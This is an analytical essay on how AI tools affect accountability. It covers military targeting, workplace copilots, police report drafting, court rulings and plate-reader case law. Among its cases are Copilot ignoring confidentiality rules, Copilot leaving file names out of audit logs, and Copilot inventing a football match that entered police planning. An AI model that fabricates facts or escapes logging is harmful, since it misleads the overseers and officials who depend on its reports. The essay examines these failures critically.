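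The Pentagon has been slow to publish what it knows about the Iran school strike. Its first reviews pointed to American responsibility within about a week, and an independent investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official attributed the subsequent delay to failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

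### Fewer people to object

The American military had recently dismantled the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan, a programme launched in 2022 to prevent such strikes. It called for more thorough planning before attacks, including live maps of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. The administration also lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force and widened the categories of people and places that forces could attack.

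*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one and that the command turned to AI instead. On the first day in Iran, when there were about 1,000 attacks, ten people working 12-hour shifts could have spent seven minutes on each attack, while one person could have spent 43 seconds. The team may never have examined every target, but one person can't do much to question a campaign of that size.

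In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. That September the Pentagon approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to work as temporary immigration judges. Neither step shows that fewer lawyers reviewed targets in Iran, but an officer who saw the dismissals might be more hesitant to object to a strike.

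Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. Some of them may be defending their own work. Still, Minab was the kind of mistake the programme was meant to prevent, since anyone mapping the civilians around the base would have been looking for places like schools. It is less certain that commanders would have listened, because staff had not looked again when the software prompted them to.

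### The case for software that protects civilians

The most serious argument that AI can reduce harm comes partly from Larry Lewis, who calculated Talon Anvil's casualty rate and later co-wrote *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a report by the research organisation CNA. The report examined thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to find out how civilians came to harm. In one, a pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly troops. A computer can compare two locations and warn the pilot if they don't match. It can also look for civilians and check old records against new images, which are tedious jobs that people skip under pressure.

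People made many terrible mistakes before AI was involved. In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) describe the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan, which killed 42 patients and staff, and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Minab strengthens the case for AI in one respect, because ordinary satellite images showed the school and software could have compared them with the database. Central Command seems to agree. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), it has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Lawfare argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but needs to repair the way it selects targets.

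The argument lacks a measured result. CNA studied how past strikes went wrong, which shows where software might help, but it did not compare strikes made with and without software. Published accuracy figures are discouraging but old. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Newer models probably do better. A tool that is less accurate than an analyst can still detect something the analyst missed, provided the analyst keeps looking too.

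To reduce total civilian harm, any gain in precision also has to outweigh the increase in strikes. In Somalia, strikes rose about 2.4-fold, so civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by about 58% to keep the death toll level. That threshold is too strict if the extra strikes end a war sooner or replace shelling that would have killed more people, and too lenient if many of the extra targets were not worth attacking.

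The military could test part of the claim outside combat by running the software over its stored target list and counting the entries that no longer match recent images.

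## What do workplace copilots do to permissions and review?

Companies also have old records that nobody has checked for years, and a workplace copilot can use them to answer anyone who asks. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, works inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs. Office workers have mostly relied on permission settings to control which files they can open, and on specialists such as lawyers and accountants when they were unsure. A copilot doesn't change the settings, but it makes mistakes in them much easier to stumble on. It also answers some of the questions that workers used to take to specialists.

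### How a copilot answers from company files

When an employee asks a question, the copilot searches the emails, chats and documents the employee has permission to open. It passes the most relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. The employee gets no new permissions, but most employees have looked at only a tiny part of what they are allowed to open.

At a hypothetical company with 2,000 staff, a personnel manager planning job cuts saves a list of names in a shared folder. When two colleagues can't open it, she gives everyone in the company access and forgets to change it back. The company has 500,000 files open to all staff, and looking at each for ten seconds would take about eight months of full-time work. An ordinary search would find the list faster, but only for someone who guessed a word in it, and the manager called it "Project Heron". With a copilot, an employee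 can ask whether the Leeds office is safe next year. The copilot looks for passages with a related meaning, so it may answer from the list.

The setting was wrong from the start, but the mistake went unnoticed because the files were inconvenient to find. Surden called this kind of undesigned barrier a latent structural constraint. The employee need not be snooping. Someone who asks for a summary of the plans for Leeds might get the names of colleagues who are about to lose their jobs. FBI staff similarly searched private messages by accident when the default included them. A reviewer who later checks the log for unauthorised access will find none, because the employee had permission.

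The company can prevent much of this by correcting file permissions before it switches the copilot on. If 1% of the files, or 5,000, are open by mistake and each takes three minutes to correct, the work takes 250 hours, which is little for a company of this size. Finding those files is harder, and staff will create new mistakes when they share documents in a hurry. Restricting every file would also make the copilot much less useful, since it helps most when it finds the report that a colleague in another department wrote three years ago.

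### When a confidentiality label failed

Some documents are too sensitive for a copilot to use, even when the employee is allowed to open them. Companies can give these documents a confidentiality label and set a data loss prevention rule that stops Copilot from using anything with that label.

In early 2026 the rule failed for some emails. Willing (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, reports that Copilot Chat summarised labelled messages in users' sent and draft folders despite the rule. Microsoft detected the fault on 21 January. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* says inboxes were unaffected, but notes that sent emails often contain the messages they reply to.

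Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The author, who writes for administrators about Microsoft's office software, tested the fix with an email about a made-up project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. The problem had affected his own organisation, but he hadn't noticed until a reader mentioned it.

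Microsoft said that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026), an anonymous blog post. This is plausible, because sent and draft folders mostly hold the user's own writing. The post argues that Microsoft's statement misses why organisations label emails. A law firm may have promised a client that no AI system will process its documents, or may worry that a summary will end up in a memo that more people read. In those cases, the failure matters even if only the email's author saw the summary. The harm was probably small, but customers had no easy way to find out that a rule they had switched on was not working.

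### A log entry without the file's name

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file although the audit log didn't show that it had opened the file. He describes the discovery in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the log recorded the conversation but left out the file's name, so an investigator could see that someone had used Copilot but not which file it had read.

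Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it on 17 August, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Korman went public after the company said it would not tell customers, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures*. Microsoft made the repair in Copilot, so customers had nothing to install, but they still had at least six weeks of records that might be incomplete. Logs matter most when somebody has to prove that something did not happen, for instance that an employee who left for a competitor never opened the price list. A company that relied on its 2025 log for this would not have known that it might have gaps.

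The FBI's filter left a similar gap, and in both cases the people who relied on the log couldn't have found the gap by reading it. A company can look for such gaps by having a tester ask Copilot about a planted file every week and checking that the log names the file. The same test with a labelled email would have caught the email fault.

Even a complete Copilot log omits the content of conversations by design. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a guide from a company that sells log analysis software, warns that putting this content in a log that administrators can read would be a major violation of privacy. A hacker who took over an administrator's account could also harvest company secrets from the log. But without the content, a reviewer who sees only the log can't tell a reasonable question from a prying one. Two people may lead Copilot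 to the same salary file, one by asking about next year's budget and the other by asking what a colleague earns.

### Tools the employer cannot see

Copilot's log has gaps, but it still gives employers far more information than they get when staff paste documents into a chatbot through personal accounts. Several surveys have tried to measure this practice, known as shadow AI, but most were sponsored by vendors.

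The largest survey is Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG paid for and the university's researchers ran independently. Two more surveys date from 2026. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports one by the security company BlackFog, and *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (Help Net Security) covers the other, by the computer maker Lenovo. Cybernews, a news site that reviews security products, ran another in August 2025, according to MarketingProfs.

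| Survey | Who paid | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2025 | KPMG and the University of Melbourne | Over 32,000 workers in 47 countries | Of those who use AI at work, 70% use free public tools and 42% use tools from their employer |
| Cybernews, 2025 | Cybernews | 1,003 employed Americans | 59% use AI tools their employer hasn't approved |
| BlackFog, 2026 | BlackFog | 2,000 British and American employees | 49% use AI tools their employer hasn't approved |
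| Lenovo, 2026 | Lenovo | 6,000 staff of large organisations in 12 countries | Between a fifth and a third use AI outside the IT department's control |

The estimates differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. A free public tool is not shadow AI if the employer allows it, and only 6% of the workers in the Melbourne survey said their employer banned generative AI, while 34% said it had no policy or guidance on it. Lenovo surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 staff, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, and these are more likely to offer an official tool. Fortune (2025) reported a much higher figure from a 2025 MIT study, which found that staff at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools, while only 40% of companies paid for official ones. But the 90% figure counts companies, not employees, and the study's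 survey covered only 153 senior leaders.

The information people put into these tools matters more than the number of people who use them. In the Melbourne survey, 48% of employees who use AI at work said they had uploaded company information, such as sales or customer data, to a public tool, even if rarely, and 34% said they did so at least sometimes. More than half had avoided revealing their use of AI or had presented its output as their own.

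Rules don't seem to help much. Uploads and other breaches of policy were most common where employers banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces with a policy on its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may not work. The figures suggest that many people ignore bans, but they don't show that bans lead to more breaches, because an employer may impose a ban after catching its staff, and employees who know the rules are more likely to realise that they have broken them.

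Managers often know about unapproved AI tools and support their use. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said this of their direct manager. The Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that 93% of the executives and senior managers who answered used such tools themselves, so an employer that expects managers to enforce its AI policy is relying on the group most likely to break it.

The best argument for giving everyone an official copilot is that staff who want AI help can get it on their phones in a minute, and then the employer has no log, no labels and no way to withdraw access. An official tool brings much of that use back to where somebody could review it. Some use will stay outside it if the official tool is worse than the free one, or if people prefer not to have their questions recorded.

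### Do people still ask a specialist?

The best evidence on how copilots change office work comes from an experiment Microsoft ran on its own product. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months between September 2023 and October 2024. About half, chosen at random, got Copilot. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, but random assignment makes the comparison between workers fair, and the researchers measured behaviour from software records rather than self-reports.

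| Each week | Before the trial | Effect of getting Copilot | Effect of using it regularly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on email | 11.7 | 1.3 fewer | 3.6 fewer |
| Email threads answered | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Hours in video meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |

In a trial of M365 Copilot, workers spent less time on email but answered about as many threads. They also finished co-written documents faster. Dillon and colleagues conclude that people changed the habits they could change alone, while anything that required agreement with colleagues stayed much the same. An earlier report on the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), found that meeting time rose significantly in as many firms as it fell.

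If workers had started asking Copilot instead of their colleagues, they should have answered fewer threads, since a question usually leads to a reply and a follow-up. Given the margin of error, the number could have fallen by at most about 2% among everyone who got Copilot and about 6% among regular users. That is reassuring, but the measure is crude because it counts a chat about lunch the same as a question to the legal department and misses the many questions people ask in person. Copilot was also new, and for the median worker who had it, nearly 90% of close colleagues did not.

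In the Melbourne survey, 48% of those who use AI at work said they at least sometimes used it instead of collaborating with or involving others. But 42% said AI had increased communication and collaboration overall, while 19% said it had reduced them. Both can be true if people ask fewer routine questions and spend the time on other conversations.

A field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble shows why people might stop asking coworkers for input. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 of the company's professionals develop product ideas with or without an AI assistant, either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Technical staff without AI favoured technical ideas and commercial staff favoured commercial ones, but this difference mostly disappeared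 with AI, so each person could cover some of the other's expertise.

This is a large saving for an employer. But another reason to involve specialists is that they might object, and the experiment provides little evidence about this because graders judged the quality of the ideas. Somebody who asks a company lawyer whether a contract clause is acceptable also tells the lawyer that the contract exists. The lawyer may notice that the customer is under sanctions, or that three other departments have promised the same customer something different. A copilot may give an equally good answer about the clause without the lawyer ever hearing of the deal.

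### Amazon's senior sign-off

At software companies, a second engineer normally reviews a code change before it goes live. In March 2026, Amazon reportedly made this review stricter for changes that engineers had made with AI.

Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week, including a six-hour outage that stopped millions of customers from checking out, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes a briefing note for a meeting about the outages, which the Financial Times obtained. The note described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius" and listed among the contributing factors a new use of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The Decoder reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's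 approval for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputes most of this. It told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a routine weekly review and denied that it had introduced new approval requirements. In a blog post, it said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved code written by AI. It said the one incident happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting, and the later one no longer mentioned AI-assisted changes. The mention could have been removed because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

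If Amazon's account is right, the software presented old information as a fresh recommendation, as in the Minab strike, though with far less at stake. A rule about AI-written code wouldn't have applied, because a human wrote the change. A senior engineer who knew the wiki was out of date might still have caught the error. That is a reason to choose reviewers for their knowledge of the system and to review risky changes whether a person or an AI wrote them.

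A sign-off rule also has to be practical for the volume of work under review. Suppose a senior engineer reviews the work of six juniors, each of whom submits two changes a day, and each review takes 20 minutes. That is four hours a day. If AI lets the juniors produce twice as much, reviewing takes the senior engineer's whole day, and he or she will be tempted to spend ten minutes on each change instead. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* makes a similar complaint, noting that Amazon has reportedly laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025. The FBI could require a lawyer's approval for every search about an American because the number of searches had already collapsed, whereas the number of changes engineers submit with AI tools is rising.

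### Three million accounts at the Pentagon

The American military opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots for office work and other tasks, to soldiers, civilian staff and contractors in December 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the department added ChatGPT and Grok. They joined Google's Gemini on the portal on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

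It's hard to say how many people use GenAI.mil, although user counts are among the simplest things to get from a log. A senior official said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had tried the portal and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day, up from 80,000 users of any kind when the second Trump administration began (Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in a week than the 1.7 million said to have ever tried the portal. In June, Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, had described the 1.5 million as daily users. One of the officials may have had an old figure.

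By April, staff had also used the portal to create 100,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Spending an hour checking each one would take 50 people a year. Many of the agents probably just format reports, and office workers have relied on unchecked spreadsheets for decades. But nobody can pick out the few that need attention without some list of what each agent can read and do.

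The department also plans to put the latest models on its secret and top secret networks, where people are supposed to have both a security clearance and a need for the information in their job. In practice, the second requirement depends partly on people not knowing where to look, so an assistant that can search files on those networks will create the same problem as at the company with the list of job cuts. It could also help enforce the requirement, for example by asking users for a reason when a question goes beyond their usual work.

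Pentagon officials also use the portal to write reports that Congress requires, which let outsiders check on the department. They have boasted of doing so, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), whose headline quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". Although some of these reports are routine, and an AI draft may be as accurate as a tired official's, an official who writes a report by hand usually has to ask the responsible office what happened, and may learn something the department would rather not tell Congress. Readers can't tell from an AI-drafted report whether anyone asked, which is also true of police reports and court filings drafted by AI.

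## What happens to the record when AI writes the first draft?

An officer who writes up an arrest has to commit to a version of events before anybody questions it. A sergeant reads the report and can send it back. A prosecutor uses it to decide on charges, and months later a defence lawyer can compare it with the video and the officer's testimony. If the officer wrote that the driver's hands were shaking and the video shows them steady on the wheel, the lawyer can question the officer about the discrepancy. The officer may also discover, while trying to justify a search in writing, that there was no good reason for it.

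Readers don't always test a police report. "Too often, police narratives become the default truth," Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said in a California Senate press release. But a reader who does want to test a report needs to know that it is the officer's own account, and when software writes the first draft, the reader can't be sure which parts are the officer's.

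### From recording to report

Axon, a large American supplier of police body cameras, makes a program called Draft One that turns the sound from an officer's camera into a draft report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the product, investigated it in 2025 using police records and Axon's manuals.

| Step | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|
| The camera records the encounter | The recording, for as long as the department keeps it |
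| A version of ChatGPT writes a draft from the audio, with bracketed gaps for the officer to fill | A log entry showing that the officer requested a draft |
| The officer corrects the draft and fills or deletes the gaps | No record of the changes |
| The officer signs a statement that the report matches their recollection | A log entry showing that the officer signed |
| The officer pastes the text into the report and closes the window | The final report, but not the draft |

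The software doesn't use the video, so a knife that nobody mentions aloud will be missing from the report unless the officer adds it. If the final report describes a threatening gesture, the officer may have seen one or the software may have inferred one from the conversation. The only way to check is to ask the officer.

Some departments can't list the reports that began as AI drafts. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they couldn't. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required reports to disclose the use of Draft One in a sentence that staff could search for. When police in Frederick, Colorado, needed such a list, Axon produced one from its own internal records. As with Clearview's free trials, the vendor knew more about the use of its tool than the police did.

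Axon openly discards Draft One's drafts. Its product manager told a roundtable that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF replied that an officer using a word processor writes every version, whereas with Draft One the software writes the first. Axon's comparison is a fair argument against storing each of the officer's edits, but it doesn't justify discarding the software's draft.

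According to EFF, Axon mainly relies on its audit log for transparency. But the log records only that the officer requested a draft and signed for it, and a signature doesn't prove that the officer read the text. Axon told Frederick's police that, on at least three occasions, a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

There is a good case for drafting reports from recordings, because officers forget things and some lie. A police sergeant in Oklahoma City told Fortune (2024) that Draft One wrote a report in eight seconds that would have taken him 30 to 45 minutes. The draft included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned and he didn't remember hearing. A reviewer can check that detail against the recording, which is better than relying on memory. But if the software had misheard the colour, the sergeant couldn't have corrected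 it from memory, and his signature adds little assurance about a detail he doesn't remember.

### Does it save time or improve reports?

*No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), the best test so far of Axon's Draft One, found that the tool did not significantly speed up report writing. The randomised trial covered 755 reports by 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized police department. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after seeing no time savings, according to Techdirt. Axon, however, advertises the tool with a claim from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that it cut report-writing time by 82%, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*.

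The trial covered one department and software that is now more than two years old, so current tools may do better. Officers may also have used the time they saved to correct the draft, as a careful department would want. In a survey after a randomised trial in one department, 48% of the officers with the AI tool said it saved them time, but their impressions do little to settle whether they used it that way.

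The ACLU describes a later study in which 92 police supervisors, with an average of almost 22 years' experience approving reports, rated the quality of 80 reports without knowing which ones AI had helped write. The AI-assisted reports were harder to read, and the supervisors rated them less accurate, though the overall scores did not differ.

The accuracy result is fragile (p = 0.038) because the study compared six qualities. If AI made no difference and the six were independent, at least one would show a gap that large about one time in five. AI reports scored lower on all six, but the same supervisors rated all six, so this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. The approval rates are more worrying. Supervisors approved both kinds of report equally often, so if the AI reports really were less accurate, the normal check did not stop them.

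British police have had similar problems. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* covers a tool in Hertfordshire that turned video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The statements were less readable than the ones officers wrote, and the evaluation also reported hallucinations (details the AI made up). Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* reports that in June 2026 the head of the national police AI centre said several forces had been told to stop drafting court statements with AI because of doubts about its reliability. He said he knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse.

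### California keeps the first draft

California addressed the missing draft with SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. A police report written with AI must name the program and disclose that AI wrote some or all of it. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed it and that its facts are true, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

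The police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, and they must keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, according to a summary by ETO, a research project that tracks AI laws. This presumably protects officers from having to defend a sentence they deleted. Before the bill passed, EFF pointed out that Draft One, as Axon then designed it, could not comply.

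Stored drafts let an auditor measure how well officers check the software. Suppose an auditor compares 300 drafts with their recordings and finds six false details, four of which the officers had corrected. The software made a mistake in about one draft in 50, and officers caught two thirds of the mistakes. Without the drafts, the auditor would find only the two errors left in the final reports, and could not tell whether the software had made two mistakes or 60.

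The law may have a gap. It defines the first draft as the "initial document or narrative produced solely by AI", so if an officer generates three drafts and uses the third, the police may not have to keep the one the officer used.

Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuse any police narrative written with AI, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. But they can't easily enforce this when an officer doesn't mention using AI.

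### A football match that never happened

AI can also put false details into a record that people write themselves. On 6 November 2025, the Birmingham football club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which brings together the council, the police and others, had to advise on whether visiting fans could attend.

On 5 September, the intelligence manager at West Midlands Police used Microsoft Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain, according to a letter to MPs from the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026). Copilot returned a match against West Ham United in London on 9 November 2023, which never took place. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day, as Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs in evidence published by the UK Parliament.

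The manager emailed the result the same day to the silver commander, the officer who planned the operation, who put it in his plan. On 17 September, the manager included it in a briefing to the first meeting held by the gold commander, who had overall charge. The silver commander then included it in a written report for the advisory group's meeting on 24 October.

| Who could have caught it | What happened |
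|---|---|
| Intelligence manager | Passed on the result without finding that it was false |
| Football officer | Found nothing in the national football policing system, then searched Google |
| Silver commander | Put the match in his plan and his report |
| Gold commander's meeting | Heard about the match, which stayed in the plan |
| Intelligence bronze commander, whose job was to gather and assess intelligence | Had no part in preparing the report |
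| The force's most senior officers | Approved the report |
| Safety Advisory Group | Received the report and did not challenge the evidence enough, according to MPs |

The football officer came closest to catching the mistake. Police across the country report trouble at matches in a national system, which held nothing on Maccabi in Britain. That could have meant that its visits had been peaceful, but the officer kept looking, according to evidence in the Home Affairs Committee's *Football Policing* (2026). Lord Mann suggested that someone should have asked the Metropolitan Police about the match Maccabi had supposedly played in London two years earlier. A phone call would probably have exposed the mistake.

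The invented match did not cause the ban by itself. The chief inspector of constabulary's *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) found that the match was not in the spoken briefings before 16 October, when the group advised giving visiting fans no tickets. But the group's chair meant to use the written report to consider the question afresh. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) adds that some of the force's claims about violence at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam also came from Copilot, and that some of these were in a letter the police sent on 10 October, before the decision. The evidence for this is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the AI-generated claims mattered.

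Cooke blamed confirmation bias. The police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police told Cooke the person in the water was a Maccabi supporter. The force said 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty, while the Dutch said 1,200. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police had thrown away his handwritten notes. People can make all these mistakes without AI. The invented match was the easiest error to disprove, but these mistakes did more to make the fans look dangerous.

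The force was also slow to find out where the match had come from. On 6 January 2026, Guildford told MPs "We do not use AI" and blamed a Google search. He learned about Copilot three days later, four months after the search. MPs accepted that he had not meant to mislead them, and said the evidence suggested the use of Copilot was unauthorised, which would make it a case of shadow AI. He has since retired. In August, the Independent Office for Police Conduct said it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member, but it has not decided whether any of them has a case to answer.

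### Two withdrawn rulings

In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained errors such as invented quotations. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts were issued before their offices had done the usual checks.

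Several people in Birmingham handled the false claim and missed it, while the judges' offices skipped a step. In both court cases, though, lawyers for the parties quickly noticed the errors. A lawyer who has lost a ruling has good reason to check its quotations, but no one at the Birmingham meetings was there to argue for the visiting fans. Lord Mann recommended that such groups include a supporters' representative, who might well have known which team West Ham played in 2023.

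### Mistakes that look like research

Experienced reviewers learn to spot the mistakes people usually make. If someone half remembers a match and writes "a couple of years ago, in London", a careful reader will ask for the date. The police report gave the competition, the stage and the exact day, which normally means somebody has looked them up. The claim was also plausible, because West Ham did play a European match that evening. A language model can produce an exact date without a source, so reviewers can no longer treat precision as a sign of research.

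The reviewer therefore has to check the facts, which takes much longer than reading. If a report contains 30 factual claims and each takes two minutes to look up, checking them all takes an hour. Checking five at random takes ten minutes, but if one of the 30 claims is false, the reviewer has only a one in six chance of finding it.

Checking a record would be quicker if authors had to give a source for every claim. If "Copilot, 5 September" had appeared beside the West Ham match, every later reader would have known that nobody had confirmed it. Software could link each sentence of a police report to the moment in the recording it came from. Sentences the officer added would have no link, so a lawyer would know which ones to ask about.

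## Which courts, lawmakers and inspectors can still reach the operator?

A defence lawyer can check one officer's work on one day by comparing the arrest report with the recording. Most outside oversight is broader or less frequent. Legislators write rules for whole systems, and an inspector may visit once a year. Once thousands of people run a tool themselves, it matters whether any of these outsiders can examine an individual officer's search.

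### From Carpenter to Chatrie

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, before they search. For decades, though, courts held that watching someone in public or reading records the person had given to a company was not a search.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) created an exception for phone location records. The FBI suspected Timothy Carpenter of a string of shop robberies and obtained 127 days of his location records from his phone companies, using a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was a search. The majority reasoned that people carry phones almost everywhere, so the records reveal private life in detail and let police trace anyone's past movements. The Court did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter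 period is also a search.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided on 29 June, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applies however little information police obtain. It rejected the government's argument that a couple of hours of data was too little to count as a search. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a "geofence" warrant ordering Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google's records placed a phone to within about 20 metres roughly every two minutes. Officers narrowed the list in two steps and then received names, including Okello Chatrie's. The vote was 6–3, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Justice Alito, who had written in 2012 that the greatest protections of privacy used to be practical ones, dissented.

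Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains that the ruling requires police to have a valid warrant for such data but leaves lower courts to decide whether this warrant was valid. By October the appeals court in Richmond had scheduled argument on the returned case, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). The trial judge had already found that the warrant plainly violated the Constitution but admitted the evidence under an exception for police who act in good faith, so evidence from an unconstitutional search can still be used at trial.

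### One deputy's search in Oklahoma

Plate readers are the next test of the courts' reach, because they record cars on public roads, where courts have long said drivers have little privacy. In January 2026, in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia rejected a challenge to Norfolk's 176 Flock cameras, which had photographed the two plaintiffs' cars about 475 and 325 times in four and a half months. The judge accepted that plate readers could at some point become intrusive enough to violate the Constitution, but found that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

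A federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, reached a different result on 1 October. In May, a Tulsa County deputy saw Melisa Kyle change lanes without signalling. Her car had a California plate, so he looked it up in Flock's national database, stopped her, searched the database again and questioned her about her travels. He then searched the car and found methamphetamine. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* that Hill threw out the evidence. Her decision relied heavily on Chatrie and was one of the first federal rulings that a search of stored plate data can violate the Fourth Amendment.

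The Oklahoma deputy's search returned more than 50 sightings over a month. Norfolk's database would hold a similar number for each of the two plaintiffs, roughly 40 to 60, because the city's cameras caught each of them two or three times a day and it keeps data for 21 days. A more important difference may be that the deputy had used the data on a particular driver, whereas Norfolk's police had never looked up either plaintiff outside the lawsuit. The Norfolk ruling also came five months before Chatrie.

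In November an Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, declined to follow Hill in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Lewis called plate data a "snapshot" of a car at one moment on a public road and said a court may not speculate about what Flock's cameras will be able to do in future (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*).

In Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts* (2026), the law professor Orin Kerr predicts that judges will move to the extremes, ruling either that a plate search is always a Fourth Amendment search or that it never is on public roads. He thinks most people would prefer something in between but sees no comfortable rule for it. If the answer depended on how many cameras a town had, police would be tempted to stay just under the limit. Hill's concern with tracking over "an extended period" has a similar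 weakness, since an officer could look up one week at a time.

Requiring a warrant for every plate search would have a judge review each one beforehand, but at ten minutes each, Atlanta's 115,578 searches would take more than 19,000 hours to review, about a year's work for ten judges. Police would presumably search less, as the FBI did after its rules tightened, and would miss some stolen cars.

Appeals courts will probably decide which view prevails. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has heard argument on plate readers, and the Norfolk drivers have appealed to the Fourth Circuit. Bilyk reported in September that a Chicago appeals court would consider a challenge to cameras in Illinois (*Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*, 2026).

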